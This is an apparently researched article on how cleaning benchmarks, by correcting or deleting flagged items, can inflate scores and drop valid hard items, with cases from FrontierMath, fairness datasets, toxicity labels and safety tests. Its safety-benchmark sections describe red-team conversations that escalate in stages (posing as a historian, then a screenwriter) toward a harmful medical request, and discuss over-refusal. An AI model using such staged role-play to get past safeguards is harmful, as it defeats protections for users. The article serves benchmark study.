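| Share of all problems removed | 1.7% | 14% |
| Share of faulty problems removed | 4% | 37% |

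Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems in total and removed 12. The share of faulty problems was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and in Tier 4, the hardest tier (38%), but a faulty Tier 4 problem was about nine times as likely to be removed. This may be because repairing a research-level problem can require solving it again, which few people can do.

Epoch AI made an earlier repair in January 2026, after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grading software for one problem was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded its stored answers, and GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gained a point. The other problem was misstated, which made the stored answers useless. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Deleting both problems would have been quicker, but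 it would have hidden that some models could solve them.

### How much removal could explain

GPT-5.5 scored much higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 35.4% on Tier 4 in April. In July, after the correction, OpenAI reported 72.5% for the same model. Its score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from 51.7% to 85.3%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on version 2 are higher "across the board", which fits a rise of this kind, and that the ranking of models is similar. It gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's July table has the same figures for that model, which suggests that OpenAI's version 2 scores are comparable with Epoch AI's. This indirectly supports GPT-5.5's 72.5% but does not confirm it.

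Removing seven problems cannot have doubled the Tier 4 score. Epoch AI tests models on the problems it keeps private, and Tier 4 had 48 of these in version 1 and has 41 now. GPT-5.5's score of 35.4% means it solved 17 of the 48. Even if it had failed all seven removed problems, removal alone would have raised its score only to 17 out of 41, or 41%.

The table extends this calculation to Tiers 1 to 3 and adds a hypothetical case in which Epoch AI deletes every faulty problem instead of correcting any. Its figures are calculated as if GPT-5.5 had failed every removed or deleted problem and all of these problems were private.

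| GPT-5.5 | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 150 of 290 (51.7%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) |
| After the actual removals only | 150 of 285 (52.6%) | 17 of 41 (41.5%) |
| After deleting every faulty problem | 150 of 162 (92.6%) | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Version 2, as reported | 85.3% | 72.5% |

On Tiers 1 to 3, removing problems accounts for at most one point of the 34-point rise in GPT-5.5's score. On version 2, the model solved about 243 of 285 problems, 93 more than before. This increase is plausible because Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems.

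Corrections probably explain only part of the increase on Tier 4. A score of 72.5% corresponds to 29 out of 40 problems, so one of the 41 probably went unscored. GPT-5.5 solved 12 more problems than in April, and Epoch AI had corrected 12. Corrections could explain the whole increase only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected problems and every problem it had solved in April. Differences between the two runs, such as chance or the amount of computing the model could use, probably contributed too. Chance matters on a test this small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems but together solved eight.

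GPT-5 Pro gained much less from the new version, rising from 13% on version 1 to 19.5%, or eight of 41 problems, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies Epoch AI's data. Correcting a problem raises a model's score only if the model can solve the corrected problem, and a weaker model often cannot. Deleting the problem also raises the scores of models that could not have solved it in any form.

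For the same reason, correction can reveal real differences between models. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.5 led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14.8 points before the correction and 25.7 points after it. Problems with wrong reference answers had counted against both models, making them look more similar than they were.

As the deletion row shows, GPT-5.5 could have scored up to 93% on Tiers 1 to 3 if Epoch AI had deleted all 128 faulty problems, compared with 85% after correction. Every deletion would have been justified, but the test would still have become easier, because GPT-5.5 did worse on the corrected problems than on the rest. This assumes that it got no credit for faulty problems in April. If it matched the recorded answer on about a dozen of them, the difference disappears. On Tier 4, however, deleting every faulty problem would have produced a lower score than correcting them did.

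### Problems that no model had solved

FrontierMath also shows how much a cruder rule could discard. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when GPT-5.2 Pro set a record by solving 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, 17 had been solved by at least one model. A maintainer who suspected errors in every problem that no model had solved might have deleted the other 31.

The June audit found faults in 19 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI had repaired two others in January. Even if all 21 were among the 31 unsolved problems, at least ten of the 31 were valid but too hard for the models of the time. Newer models have since solved them. LLM Reference lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on the private Tier 4 problems in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%.

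These scores are also good evidence that the corrected answer key is right, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong recorded answer to a research problem by accident. OpenAI's access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which it has as FrontierMath's funder, complicates this evidence. But when GPT-5.2 Pro set its record, it solved only 18% of those 28, compared with 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, so there was no sign then that access had helped.

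Deleting the 31 unsolved problems would have raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 31% to 88%. Tier 4 would have looked nearly solved while the best model was still failing at least ten valid problems.

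## Rare groups in data about people

Deleting a few items from a small test set can change the score a lot, as on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The same is true of the score for a small group of people within a large test set. If a detector flags correctly labelled items from that group more often than those from other groups, deleting the flagged items can make a model look much better for the group while hardly changing the overall score.

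There is good reason to expect such flags. Suppose most of the blond people in a collection of portraits are women. A classifier will learn to use signs of gender as evidence of hair colour, because this works for nearly everyone. For a blond man, signs that he is a man count as evidence against "blond", and the training data contains too few blond men to correct this. The classifier therefore gives "blond" a low probability, and the correct label looks like a mistake.

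*Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness in confident learning. The method sets a separate threshold for each class, but this does not solve the problem because most items in each class usually come from the larger group.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the same weakness to help small groups. Their method has three steps:

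1. Train a first model for a limited time, so that it learns the common patterns but does not memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training items that it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with each item in the error set repeated a fixed number of times.

A cleaner that trusted the first model would delete the items that this method repeats.

The researchers tested the method on four data sets, each with a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, few men are blond. In MNLI, sentences with words such as "never" are often contradictions. In CivilComments, online comments that mention some identities are often toxic. The worst group is the one on which an ordinary model is least accurate, such as blond men in CelebA.

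| Data set | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set | Share of the group selected | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 57.4% | 69.3% |

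Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points on average, while average accuracy fell by about 4. The mix of groups in the error set seems to matter more than which individual items it contains. Replacing each selected Waterbirds item with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

The published rates also show that deleting CelebA's error set would remove about 95% of the blond men, 49% of the blonde women, 3% of the other men and 0.1% of the other women. Comparing all men with all women would hide most of this, because blond men are a tiny share of men.

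Nobody checked how many of the selected labels were wrong, so these are not rates of false flags. Liu and colleagues also deliberately stopped training the first model early and chose data sets where ordinary training was known to fail. A detector built on a better classifier would probably select fewer valid items.

Wrong labels complicate the comparison further. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that when labels are noisy, mislabelled items from the large group can dominate the error set. Repeating those items would teach the second model the wrong labels.

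Deletion can still ruin the data on the small group in that case. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a data set with two classes, and 5% of all labels are wrong at random. The first model classifies everyone in the large group correctly and everyone in the small group incorrectly. Its error set contains the mislabelled items from the large group (4.95% of the data) and the correctly labelled items from the small group (0.95%). Deleting the error set would have a precision of 84%, better than most detectors in earlier sections, but it would remove every correctly labelled item from the small group and leave only the mislabelled ones.

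### Flags by sex, race and age

Measurements on real records do not always fit this expectation. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined five data sets often used to study fairness. Two contain US census records, two concern credit, and one concerns heart disease, with sizes from 1,000 to 378,817 people. The researchers compared privileged groups, such as men and white people, with everyone else. They looked for missing values, applied three rules for finding unusual numbers, and ran cleanlab with a simple classifier (logistic regression) to find label errors.

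Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, but Cleanlab flagged records from the privileged group more often in four of six. When the researchers separated the flags by the direction of the suspected mistake, they found no significant difference between groups in most cases.

One possible reason is that a detector flags items its classifier predicts poorly, and these may not be concentrated in the smaller group. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women in a data set have high incomes, and a crude classifier predicts a low income for everyone. Its predictions differ from 30% of the men's labels but only 10% of the women's. It is still wrong about every high-earning woman, so a detector based on it could flag them all.

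Guha and colleagues suggest another explanation in an extended version from 2024. The detectors may recognise only the kinds of error common in the majority, and so miss errors in other groups. The study cannot test this or show how many flags in either group were false, because nobody knows which labels in these data sets are wrong.

The researchers then repaired the data automatically and trained 26,400 models to measure the effects. For label errors, they switched the flagged labels in the training data instead of deleting the items. They used two measures of fairness and counted a smaller gap between groups as an improvement. Equal opportunity compares the share of people qualified for a good outcome, such as a loan, whom the model approves in each group. Predictive parity compares the share of approved people in each group who qualify.

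The table gives the extended version's results for groups defined by one characteristic. Each cell shows the share of comparisons in which a measure improved and the share in which it got worse. The rest showed no significant change.

| Repair | Accuracy | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 44% better, 13% worse | 15% better, 37% worse | 31% better, 22% worse |
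| Unusual numbers | 22% better, 48% worse | 4% better, 49% worse | 15% better, 24% worse |
| Flagged labels | 62% better, 24% worse | 81% better, 5% worse | 33% better, 48% worse |

The paper's title fits label repair less well than the other two repairs, because label repair usually improved equal opportunity. But the label results come from only 21 comparisons per measure. They also differ from the 2023 results, in which label repair improved accuracy in 38 of 42 cases and never reduced it. Before the second version, the researchers fixed a bug in the benchmark software that had sometimes assigned results to the wrong cleaning method, which may explain the difference.

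Giving a detector information about groups may help. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each group, ran both on all the data, and lowered the thresholds so that less confident items could stay. They tested this on census records after relabelling about 20% of low-earning men as high earners and about 20% of high-earning women as low earners. A model trained on data cleaned this way had an error rate of 15.8%, compared with 22.6% after ordinary confident learning. The method changes several things at once, so the improvement may not come only from the lower thresholds.

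### Reddened skin in photographs

The closest direct measurement of flags by group is in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (October 2026). Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues studied SkinCon, a collection of photographs of skin diseases in which annotators marked signs such as scars and erythema (reddening) as present or absent. After removing near-duplicates, they had 2,217 images, of which 1,176 showed light skin and 242 showed dark skin.

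Annotators marked erythema (redness) much less often on dark skin, even for the same disease, with odds 0.17 times those for light skin. If they marked it in half of the light-skin images of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin images. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the annotators probably missed some of it.

A model trained on these labels learned the same pattern, and cleanlab's flags reflected it. Cleanlab flagged the label "erythema present" 3.0 to 4.3 times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "erythema absent" about half as often. Because these differences partly offset each other, the overall flag rate was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high on dark skin, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only the total number of flags could have missed both differences.

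Deleting the flagged labels would therefore remove many of the few recorded cases of erythema on dark skin, while keeping most of the cases where it was probably present but not recorded. The cleaned test set would be worse for measuring whether a model can recognise erythema on dark skin.

To see whether detectors could find the omissions, the researchers looked for images where SkinCon marks erythema as absent but a caption checked by dermatologists mentions it. They measured how often a detector ranked such an image above one whose caption does not mention erythema, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Confident learning did so 63% of the time, and a rule that used only the name of the disease did so 72% of the time. On dark skin, where there were only 37 suspected omissions, the figures were 47% and 62%.

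The study cannot establish which individual labels are wrong. The dermatologists who wrote the captions saw the same photographs, and may have missed the same signs or mentioned redness because they expected it with that disease. The estimate from the captions was also too uncertain to confirm that omissions are more common on dark skin. The results come from one data set and one type of model.

### Speakers and dialects

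Speech tests can lose difficult items when researchers remove whole speakers. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that leaving outlying speakers out of a group's average can make sense, because one person with unusual speech can dominate the average of a small group. They estimate that, under typical assumptions, a fairness test needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point difference in error rates, and many tests have fewer.

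An outlying speaker may represent people whom the system serves badly. Suppose a system gets 10% of the words wrong for 19 speakers in a group and 70% wrong for the twentieth. The group's average error rate is 13%, and it falls to 10% without that speaker. If the extra errors come from a heavy accent that is common in the group outside the test, 10% is too low. Reporting both averages would avoid having to decide whether to exclude the speaker. Filtering out noisy recordings carries a similar risk. Herron and colleagues note that some groups, such as poorer speakers in a test called Fair-speech, are more likely to have noisy recordings.

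A project on Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, three languages spoken in Kenya, deliberately kept hard but valid recordings. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) explains that accents, dialects, rare names and switching between languages can all raise error rates in valid recordings, and that removing these recordings would bias the data towards "an artificially easy language variety". The project routinely rejects only items with a demonstrable fault, such as missing audio or corrupt text. If an experiment leaves out other items that may be valid, the developers must report this with every result. They wrote these rules for training data, but the rules would also suit a test set.

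Automatic filters for written text can also treat dialects differently. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the blocked-word list used to build C4, a large collection of web text, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. The study also tested 16 newer filters on texts in African American and White varieties of English. These filters select training text and do not check answer keys, but test-set maintainers could compare a detector's flags across dialects in the same way.

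### From training data to test sets

No study appears to have measured how often a detector flags correct labels in each demographic group on a test set with verified labels. Larson and Leach broke down cleanlab's precision and recall on their fully reviewed test set, but by document type. The evidence about people comes from training data, unverified records and the skin photographs.

A detector should produce false flags in test sets in the same way, because it compares predictions with labels whatever the data is used for. The measured effects on accuracy and fairness do not apply to test sets. Liu and colleagues and Guha and colleagues changed the training data and measured the resulting models, and neither team deleted flagged items from a test set. Removing a small group from the training data can lower a model's score on that group, but removing the group's hard items from the test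 raises it.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A test set has 10,000 items about people, all with correct answer keys. Of these, 300 concern a small group and the rest concern a large one. A model answers 90% of the large-group items and 70% of the small-group items correctly. The detector flags 50 of the 970 large-group items the model gets wrong, 40 of the 90 small-group items it gets wrong, and none of the items it gets right. The maintainers delete all 90 flagged items.

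| | Correct answers | Items before | Score before | Items after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 8,730 | 9,700 | 90.0% | 9,650 | 90.5% |
| Small group | 210 | 300 | 70.0% | 260 | 80.8% |
| Everyone | 8,940 | 10,000 | 89.4% | 9,910 | 90.2% |

The overall score rises by 0.8 points, which few people would question. The small group's score rises by 10.8 points, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 9.7, although the model has not changed.

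The gap would shrink a little even if the detector flagged the same share of misses in both groups. If that share were 10%, the large group's score would rise by 0.9 points and the small group's by 2.2, because misses make up a larger share of the small group's items.

Leaving wrong labels in place can also distort results for small groups. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept their models fixed and switched up to 30% of the test labels at random. They measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. In all six tasks, this error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest.

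*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) recommends collecting several labels for rare training items instead of dropping them. In the invented test set, collecting five new labels for each of the small group's 40 flagged items would take only 200 judgments. A majority vote could still override the annotators who know the group best, and reviewers can repeat the original mistake if they look for the wrong sign. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that annotation guidelines describe how erythema looks on dark skin, where it often appears violet or dusky instead of red.

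## Toxicity and safety test sets

People from different groups often disagree about whether a comment is toxic or a request harmful. Builders of safety tests use two kinds of filter on such items. The disagreement filter drops items when annotators disagree about whether they are harmful. A recognition filter drops requests that too few models treat as harmful, usually judged by how many models refuse to answer. The two can remove very different items, because most models may answer a request that people agree is harmful, or refuse one that people disagree about.

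### Stable opinions about toxic comments

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much disagreement a majority label conceals. Their largest data set, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments, and 4 to 10 people judged whether each was toxic. Some of the disagreement comes from slips and changes of mind. To separate this from real differences of opinion, the researchers tried to recover each annotator's primary label, the one that person would choose most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers.

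The method uses about 100,000 ratings from annotators who saw the same comment more than once. If p is the probability that a rating differs from the annotator's primary label, two ratings by the same person will differ at the rate

r = 2p(1 − p)

because one of the two must be a slip and the other not. Solving for p gives (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. The researchers calculated this separately for comments with different levels of agreement. Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p is about 0.18. The method then subtracts the expected slips from each label's share. If six people call a comment toxic and four do not, the estimated split in primary labels is about two to one. Slips explain some of the disagreement, but a substantial minority remains.

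Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. Their measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The imaginary classifier scores a perfect 1.0 against the majority labels but only 0.73 against individual primary labels. A real classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Scores fell much less on tasks with clearer answers, where the imaginary classifier still matched 91% of primary labels for small photographs and 99.7% for the meanings of ambiguous words.

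The imaginary classifier also found only 49% of the "toxic" primary labels. The rest came from people who considered a comment toxic when most annotators did not. A filter that deleted every disputed comment would discard all of those judgments and raise the classifier's score to 1.0 again. Gordon and colleagues object to such filters because the deleted comments are the hardest and will still appear once the classifier is in use. Unlike the distributional scoring described earlier for sentence pairs, their method evaluates a single decision, because a website must either remove a comment or leave it up.

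The fall to 0.73 is good evidence that majority labels make toxicity classifiers look better than many annotators would judge them to be. It does not measure the effect of deletion, because the researchers changed the scoring and kept every comment. The exact size of the fall is also uncertain, since a second way of estimating p, from patterns across annotators, puts the imaginary classifier at 0.81. When the researchers checked the method on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, it closed only about a third of the gap between the uncorrected ROC AUC and the one based on those people's most common answers.

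People disagree about toxicity so often that a strict filter could remove most of a test set. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. That figure includes disagreement about whether they would be comfortable seeing a comment on any platform.

### Raters and experts in DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a deliberately varied group of people to rate the safety of conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the larger set, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. In the smaller set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations, and 104 raters remained after the team removed the careless ones. The team had aimed for equal numbers of raters across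 three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups.

Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall rating "unsafe". About 33% of the overall ratings were "unsafe", 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

The groups differed in how much their members agreed. The most popular answer received a larger share of votes among white raters than in other groups, and a smaller share among multiracial raters. By a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed most. The same agreement threshold could therefore remove different conversations depending on who the raters are, though this is an inference because Aroyo and colleagues did not filter the conversations.

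Trust and safety experts also labelled the smaller set, and their label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. On 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and the reverse happened on 4%. A rule that kept only the conversations where the two agreed would delete about 119 of the 350, including about 105 that the experts had judged unsafe. The experts may have noticed harms that the raters overlooked, or applied stricter rules than most people would.

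### Disputed items in newer safety tests

Some newer data sets keep disputed items. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a data set for training and testing safety classifiers, has at least three annotations per item and uses the majority vote, although annotators agreed only about 74% of the time. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three models from different developers label 32,460 conversations. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on whether the conversation was safe and, if not, which kinds of harm it involved. The other 12,327 conversations, 38% of the set, went to human reviewers instead of being deleted. People did not review the 20,133 labels on which the models agreed, so mistakes that all three share can survive.

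*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risk, shows how much the choice of removal rule matters. Annotators reviewed a sample of 251 items, and the team dropped eight (3%), four for unclear context and four for having more than one defensible label. Of the 243 items kept, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority label and 11 were tied. Senior reviewers settled the cases that remained unresolved. Requiring unanimity would have removed 86 of the 251 items (34%).

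*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of 5,500 test cases from ten countries, had two native speakers per country judge whether each candidate was valid, and discarded any that either speaker rejected. The two agreed on 92.7% to 98.1% of these decisions, so disagreements removed roughly 2% to 7% of the candidates. That loss is modest, but it could include harms that only one of the two recognised.

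Models identify ambiguous items less reliably. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a widely used safety data set. A filter that required two models to agree would remove that share, and the items removed would depend on which models were used.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded AI judges' safety policy without changing its meaning, to test whether the judges changed their verdicts mainly on ambiguous cases. They used records of AI agents' actions that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. The data set keeps the roughly 10% of records on which the two human labels differ, so anyone can report results with and without them. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on records with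 a clear human label, so a filter that removed every record on which these judges changed their verdicts would also remove clear cases.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, provides the closest evidence that such filters make a safety test easier. Ambiguous safety labels were concentrated on harder prompts and, especially, on poor or confusing output, so removing ambiguous cases would tend to remove harder prompts. Some of that removal would be reasonable, since it is hard to judge a model's safety from garbled text. The study did not measure how much scores would rise.

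### A medical test built from refused questions

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, used a recognition filter. Five language models wrote 3,350 candidate questions designed to violate 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Another five models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, then answered every question. Software detected refusals by searching for Japanese phrases such as "I cannot answer", and a question stayed only if at least two of the five models refused. The filter kept 1,935 questions and removed 1,415, or 42%.

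The remaining questions became conversations that lead up to the harmful request in stages. In one, the user wants to force uninsured foreign patients to pay before treatment. The user first poses as a historian, then as a screenwriter, and finally asks for a staff manual. The final test has 2,345 conversations of three turns each, and two language models score every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

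At least four of the five models seemed to answer each removed question, since their responses contained none of the refusal phrases. Some of these questions were probably harmless. But a harmful question that nearly every model answers is among the most useful in a safety test, because it exposes a failure that several developers have missed. The filter removes these questions and keeps the ones that models already tend to refuse.

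The rule makes the five filtering models appear to refuse more often. It removed the questions that at most one of the five (20%) refused and kept those that at least two (40%) refused. Because it removed 42% of the candidates, the models' average refusal rate must be at least 8 percentage points higher on the remaining questions than on all the candidates, whatever the questions were about.

The filter may also have raised the benchmark's published safety scores, but this is only an inference. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the removed questions were harmful, and the medical professionals who reviewed the final conversations saw only those based on questions that had passed the filter. The search for refusal phrases may also have missed good answers. A model that explains why a request is unethical and suggests a lawful alternative may never write "I cannot answer", but the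 judges could still give it a high score. Removing questions that received such answers could even lower a model's score. The published scores also come from staged conversations, which may get models to answer questions they refuse when asked directly.

### Refusal rates before and after the filter

An invented example shows how the filter could raise every model's score. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate questions, 600 are easy to recognise as harmful, 250 are harmful in a way that models often miss, and 150 are not clearly harmful. Each of the five filtering models independently refuses 80% of the easily recognised questions, 20% of the often-missed ones and 5% of the unclear ones. The table shows how many questions at least two of them refuse, and the refusal rates of two models under test, one related to a filtering model and one from an outside family.

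| Questions | Candidates | Kept | Related model refuses | Outside model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and easy to recognise | 600 | 596 | 80% | 70% |
| Harmful but often missed | 250 | 66 | 20% | 10% |
| Not clearly harmful | 150 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 665 | | |

The filter removes nearly all of the unclear questions, as intended, but it also removes 188 harmful ones, more than half of the 335 deletions.

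| Questions scored | Related model refuses | Outside model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| The 850 harmful ones | 62.4% | 52.4% |
| The 665 that the filter keeps | 73.7% | 63.8% |

A perfect filter would remove only the 150 unclear questions and raise the related model's refusal rate from 53.8% to 62.4%. The other 11 points of the increase come from removing harmful questions. The related model answers 320 of the 850 harmful questions, and the filter removes about 148 of those 320. The outside model also gains about 11 points, even though it had no part in the filtering, because it tends to fail on the same questions.

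### The check for favoured model families

Liu and colleagues recognised that the filter might favour models from the five families that ran it. They compared 15 models from those families with three from outside (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). The outside models averaged 6.2 out of 10. Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8 each, Qwen models 6.3, Gemini models 5.7 and DeepSeek models 5.6. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that had both filtered the questions and taken the test, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1. A statistical test on the model averages found no significant difference between the five families' models and the outside models (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues concluded that the high scores of Claude and GPT models more likely reflect strong safety training than an advantage from the filter.

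The check is weak evidence even on that question, because it has only three outside models. The 15 related models averaged about 1.1 points higher, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated with another method, was 0.03 to 2.11, which just excludes zero. The researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out some remaining effect.

Even a much larger version of this check could not show whether the filter raised every model's score, because it compares models only on the questions that passed. In the invented example, the related model leads by 10 points on both the 850 harmful questions and the filtered set. The check would correctly show that the filter favoured neither model, but not that it had raised both refusal rates by 11 points. Detecting a shared rise requires the models' results on the removed questions, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

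*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many failures this kind of filter might hide. The study tested seven open models on 6,000 unfiltered prompts, about half of them malicious. An AI judge classed 1,535 of the 41,944 replies as harmful. Harmful replies came from at least one model on 509 prompts, from exactly one on 159, and from all seven on 18.

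A filter that required two refusals would remove those 18 prompts and any on which six of the seven models failed, assuming that a harmful reply is never also a refusal. The 18 prompts are only 0.3% of all the prompts but account for 126 harmful replies, 8% of the total. Most failures were on prompts that several models handled safely, which suggests that the filter would have a modest effect on scores in this collection. The effect could be larger for medical ethics, where the harm in a question may be harder to recognise than in the blunt malicious requests that Mishra and colleagues used. The loss of 42% of the candidate questions in *JMedEthicBench* is consistent with this, but it could also be because many of them were harmless.

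The study also shows why the choice of filtering models matters. On 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family failed and none of the other four did. If those three had been the only filtering models, the filter would have removed these prompts, erasing 129 failures by Gemma models and none by the others. Using five families, as Liu and colleagues did, protects against favouring one family in this way, but the filter can still remove harmful questions that all the families miss. The item response analysis described earlier had a similar gap, since safety items on which every model agreed had dropped out before the fitting began.

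### The case for removing unclear questions

Filtering is still justified because it is unfair to count a helpful answer as a failure when the question is not clearly harmful. For example, a doctor might ask how hospitals decide whom to treat first when beds are short, and a good explanation would be an appropriate response. If the test penalises such answers, the easiest way to score well is to refuse everything.

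Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, gave the prompts from five safety benchmarks to 13 models and graded every reply with each benchmark's scoring method. The ForbiddenQuestions method, an extreme case, counts almost any answer as unsafe, and it flagged 97% of the replies to that benchmark's own prompts. The other four methods flagged between 12% and 45% of the same replies. A test that treats answering as failure therefore needs questions that a safe model should refuse.

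The study also suggests which filters help. Two of the benchmarks, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, selected prompts that ask for something specific that a model could provide in text. On these prompts, the share of replies rated unsafe varied least between scoring methods, with an average standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. It varied most, at about 20 points, on prompts from HarmEval, whose builders kept those that an older classifier rated as highly toxic. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the filters may not be the whole explanation. But the result supports selecting prompts for a clear and specific harm, which is different from selecting those that software readily recognises as harmful.

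A classifier can also serve as a recognition filter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, started with 440 prompts from the safety test SORRY-Bench. It kept the 353 that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe and dropped the other 87, or 20%. Some of those may well have been harmful, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 classified only 70% of conversations correctly in tests by Mo and colleagues. The loss matters less here than it would in an estimate of how often models refuse harmful requests, because studying how models word their refusals requires prompts they are likely to refuse.

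*JMedEthicBench* has a similar defence. It tests whether a model gives in under pressure over several turns, which cannot be measured with a question the model would have answered immediately. It therefore makes sense to start with questions that models tend to refuse, as long as nobody takes the score as an estimate of how safely the models handle harmful medical questions in general.

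## How to test whether cleaning removed valid hard items

Four checks can show whether a filter like the one behind *JMedEthicBench* removed valid hard items, or at least how much their removal could have raised the scores. Comparing removal rates and bounding the score require only counts. Auditing a sample requires expert time, and rebuilding the filter requires every model's answer to every item.

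This section uses one invented test set throughout. A detector flagged 800 of its 10,000 items, and the maintainers deleted them all. Before the deletion, a model matched the recorded answer on 8,200 items, or 82.0%. Only 160 of those matches were on deleted items, so the model now scores 8,040 out of 9,200, or 87.4%.

### Removal rates by difficulty, topic and group

The easiest check is to count deletions within difficulty categories assigned before the cleaning. The difficulty ratings must come from people, because if "hard" means that models often fail an item, items with wrong answer keys will also count as hard, and hard items will have a high removal rate even if every deletion was right.

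Suppose annotators had rated 3,000 of the invented items as hard and 7,000 as easy, and the maintainers deleted 520 hard items (17.3%) and 280 easy ones (4.0%). If they had deleted 800 items at random, about 240 would have been hard, and 95% of the time the number would fall between 216 and 264. The maintainers should also count deletions by group of people and by recorded answer, since the flags on dark skin differed most when "present" and "absent" labels were counted separately.

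*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) shows how much filtering can change a test's mix of topics. The paper's filter makes tests harder, mainly by removing questions that seven models all answer correctly with high confidence. It removed 43% of MMLU overall, including 73% of the questions on high-school government and politics but only 3% of those on college mathematics. Professional law grew from 11% to 17% of the test. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the mix of questions stayed the same.

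Counts by topic can also expose simple bugs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one of the two tests in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* from 15 years of Taiwan's national exams. Early versions of their filter to remove English-language questions deleted 18,634 valid medical questions because the answer options contained English terms. A loose search for questions that depend on a missing figure also matched library-science questions, because a Chinese word for books contains the character for "figure".

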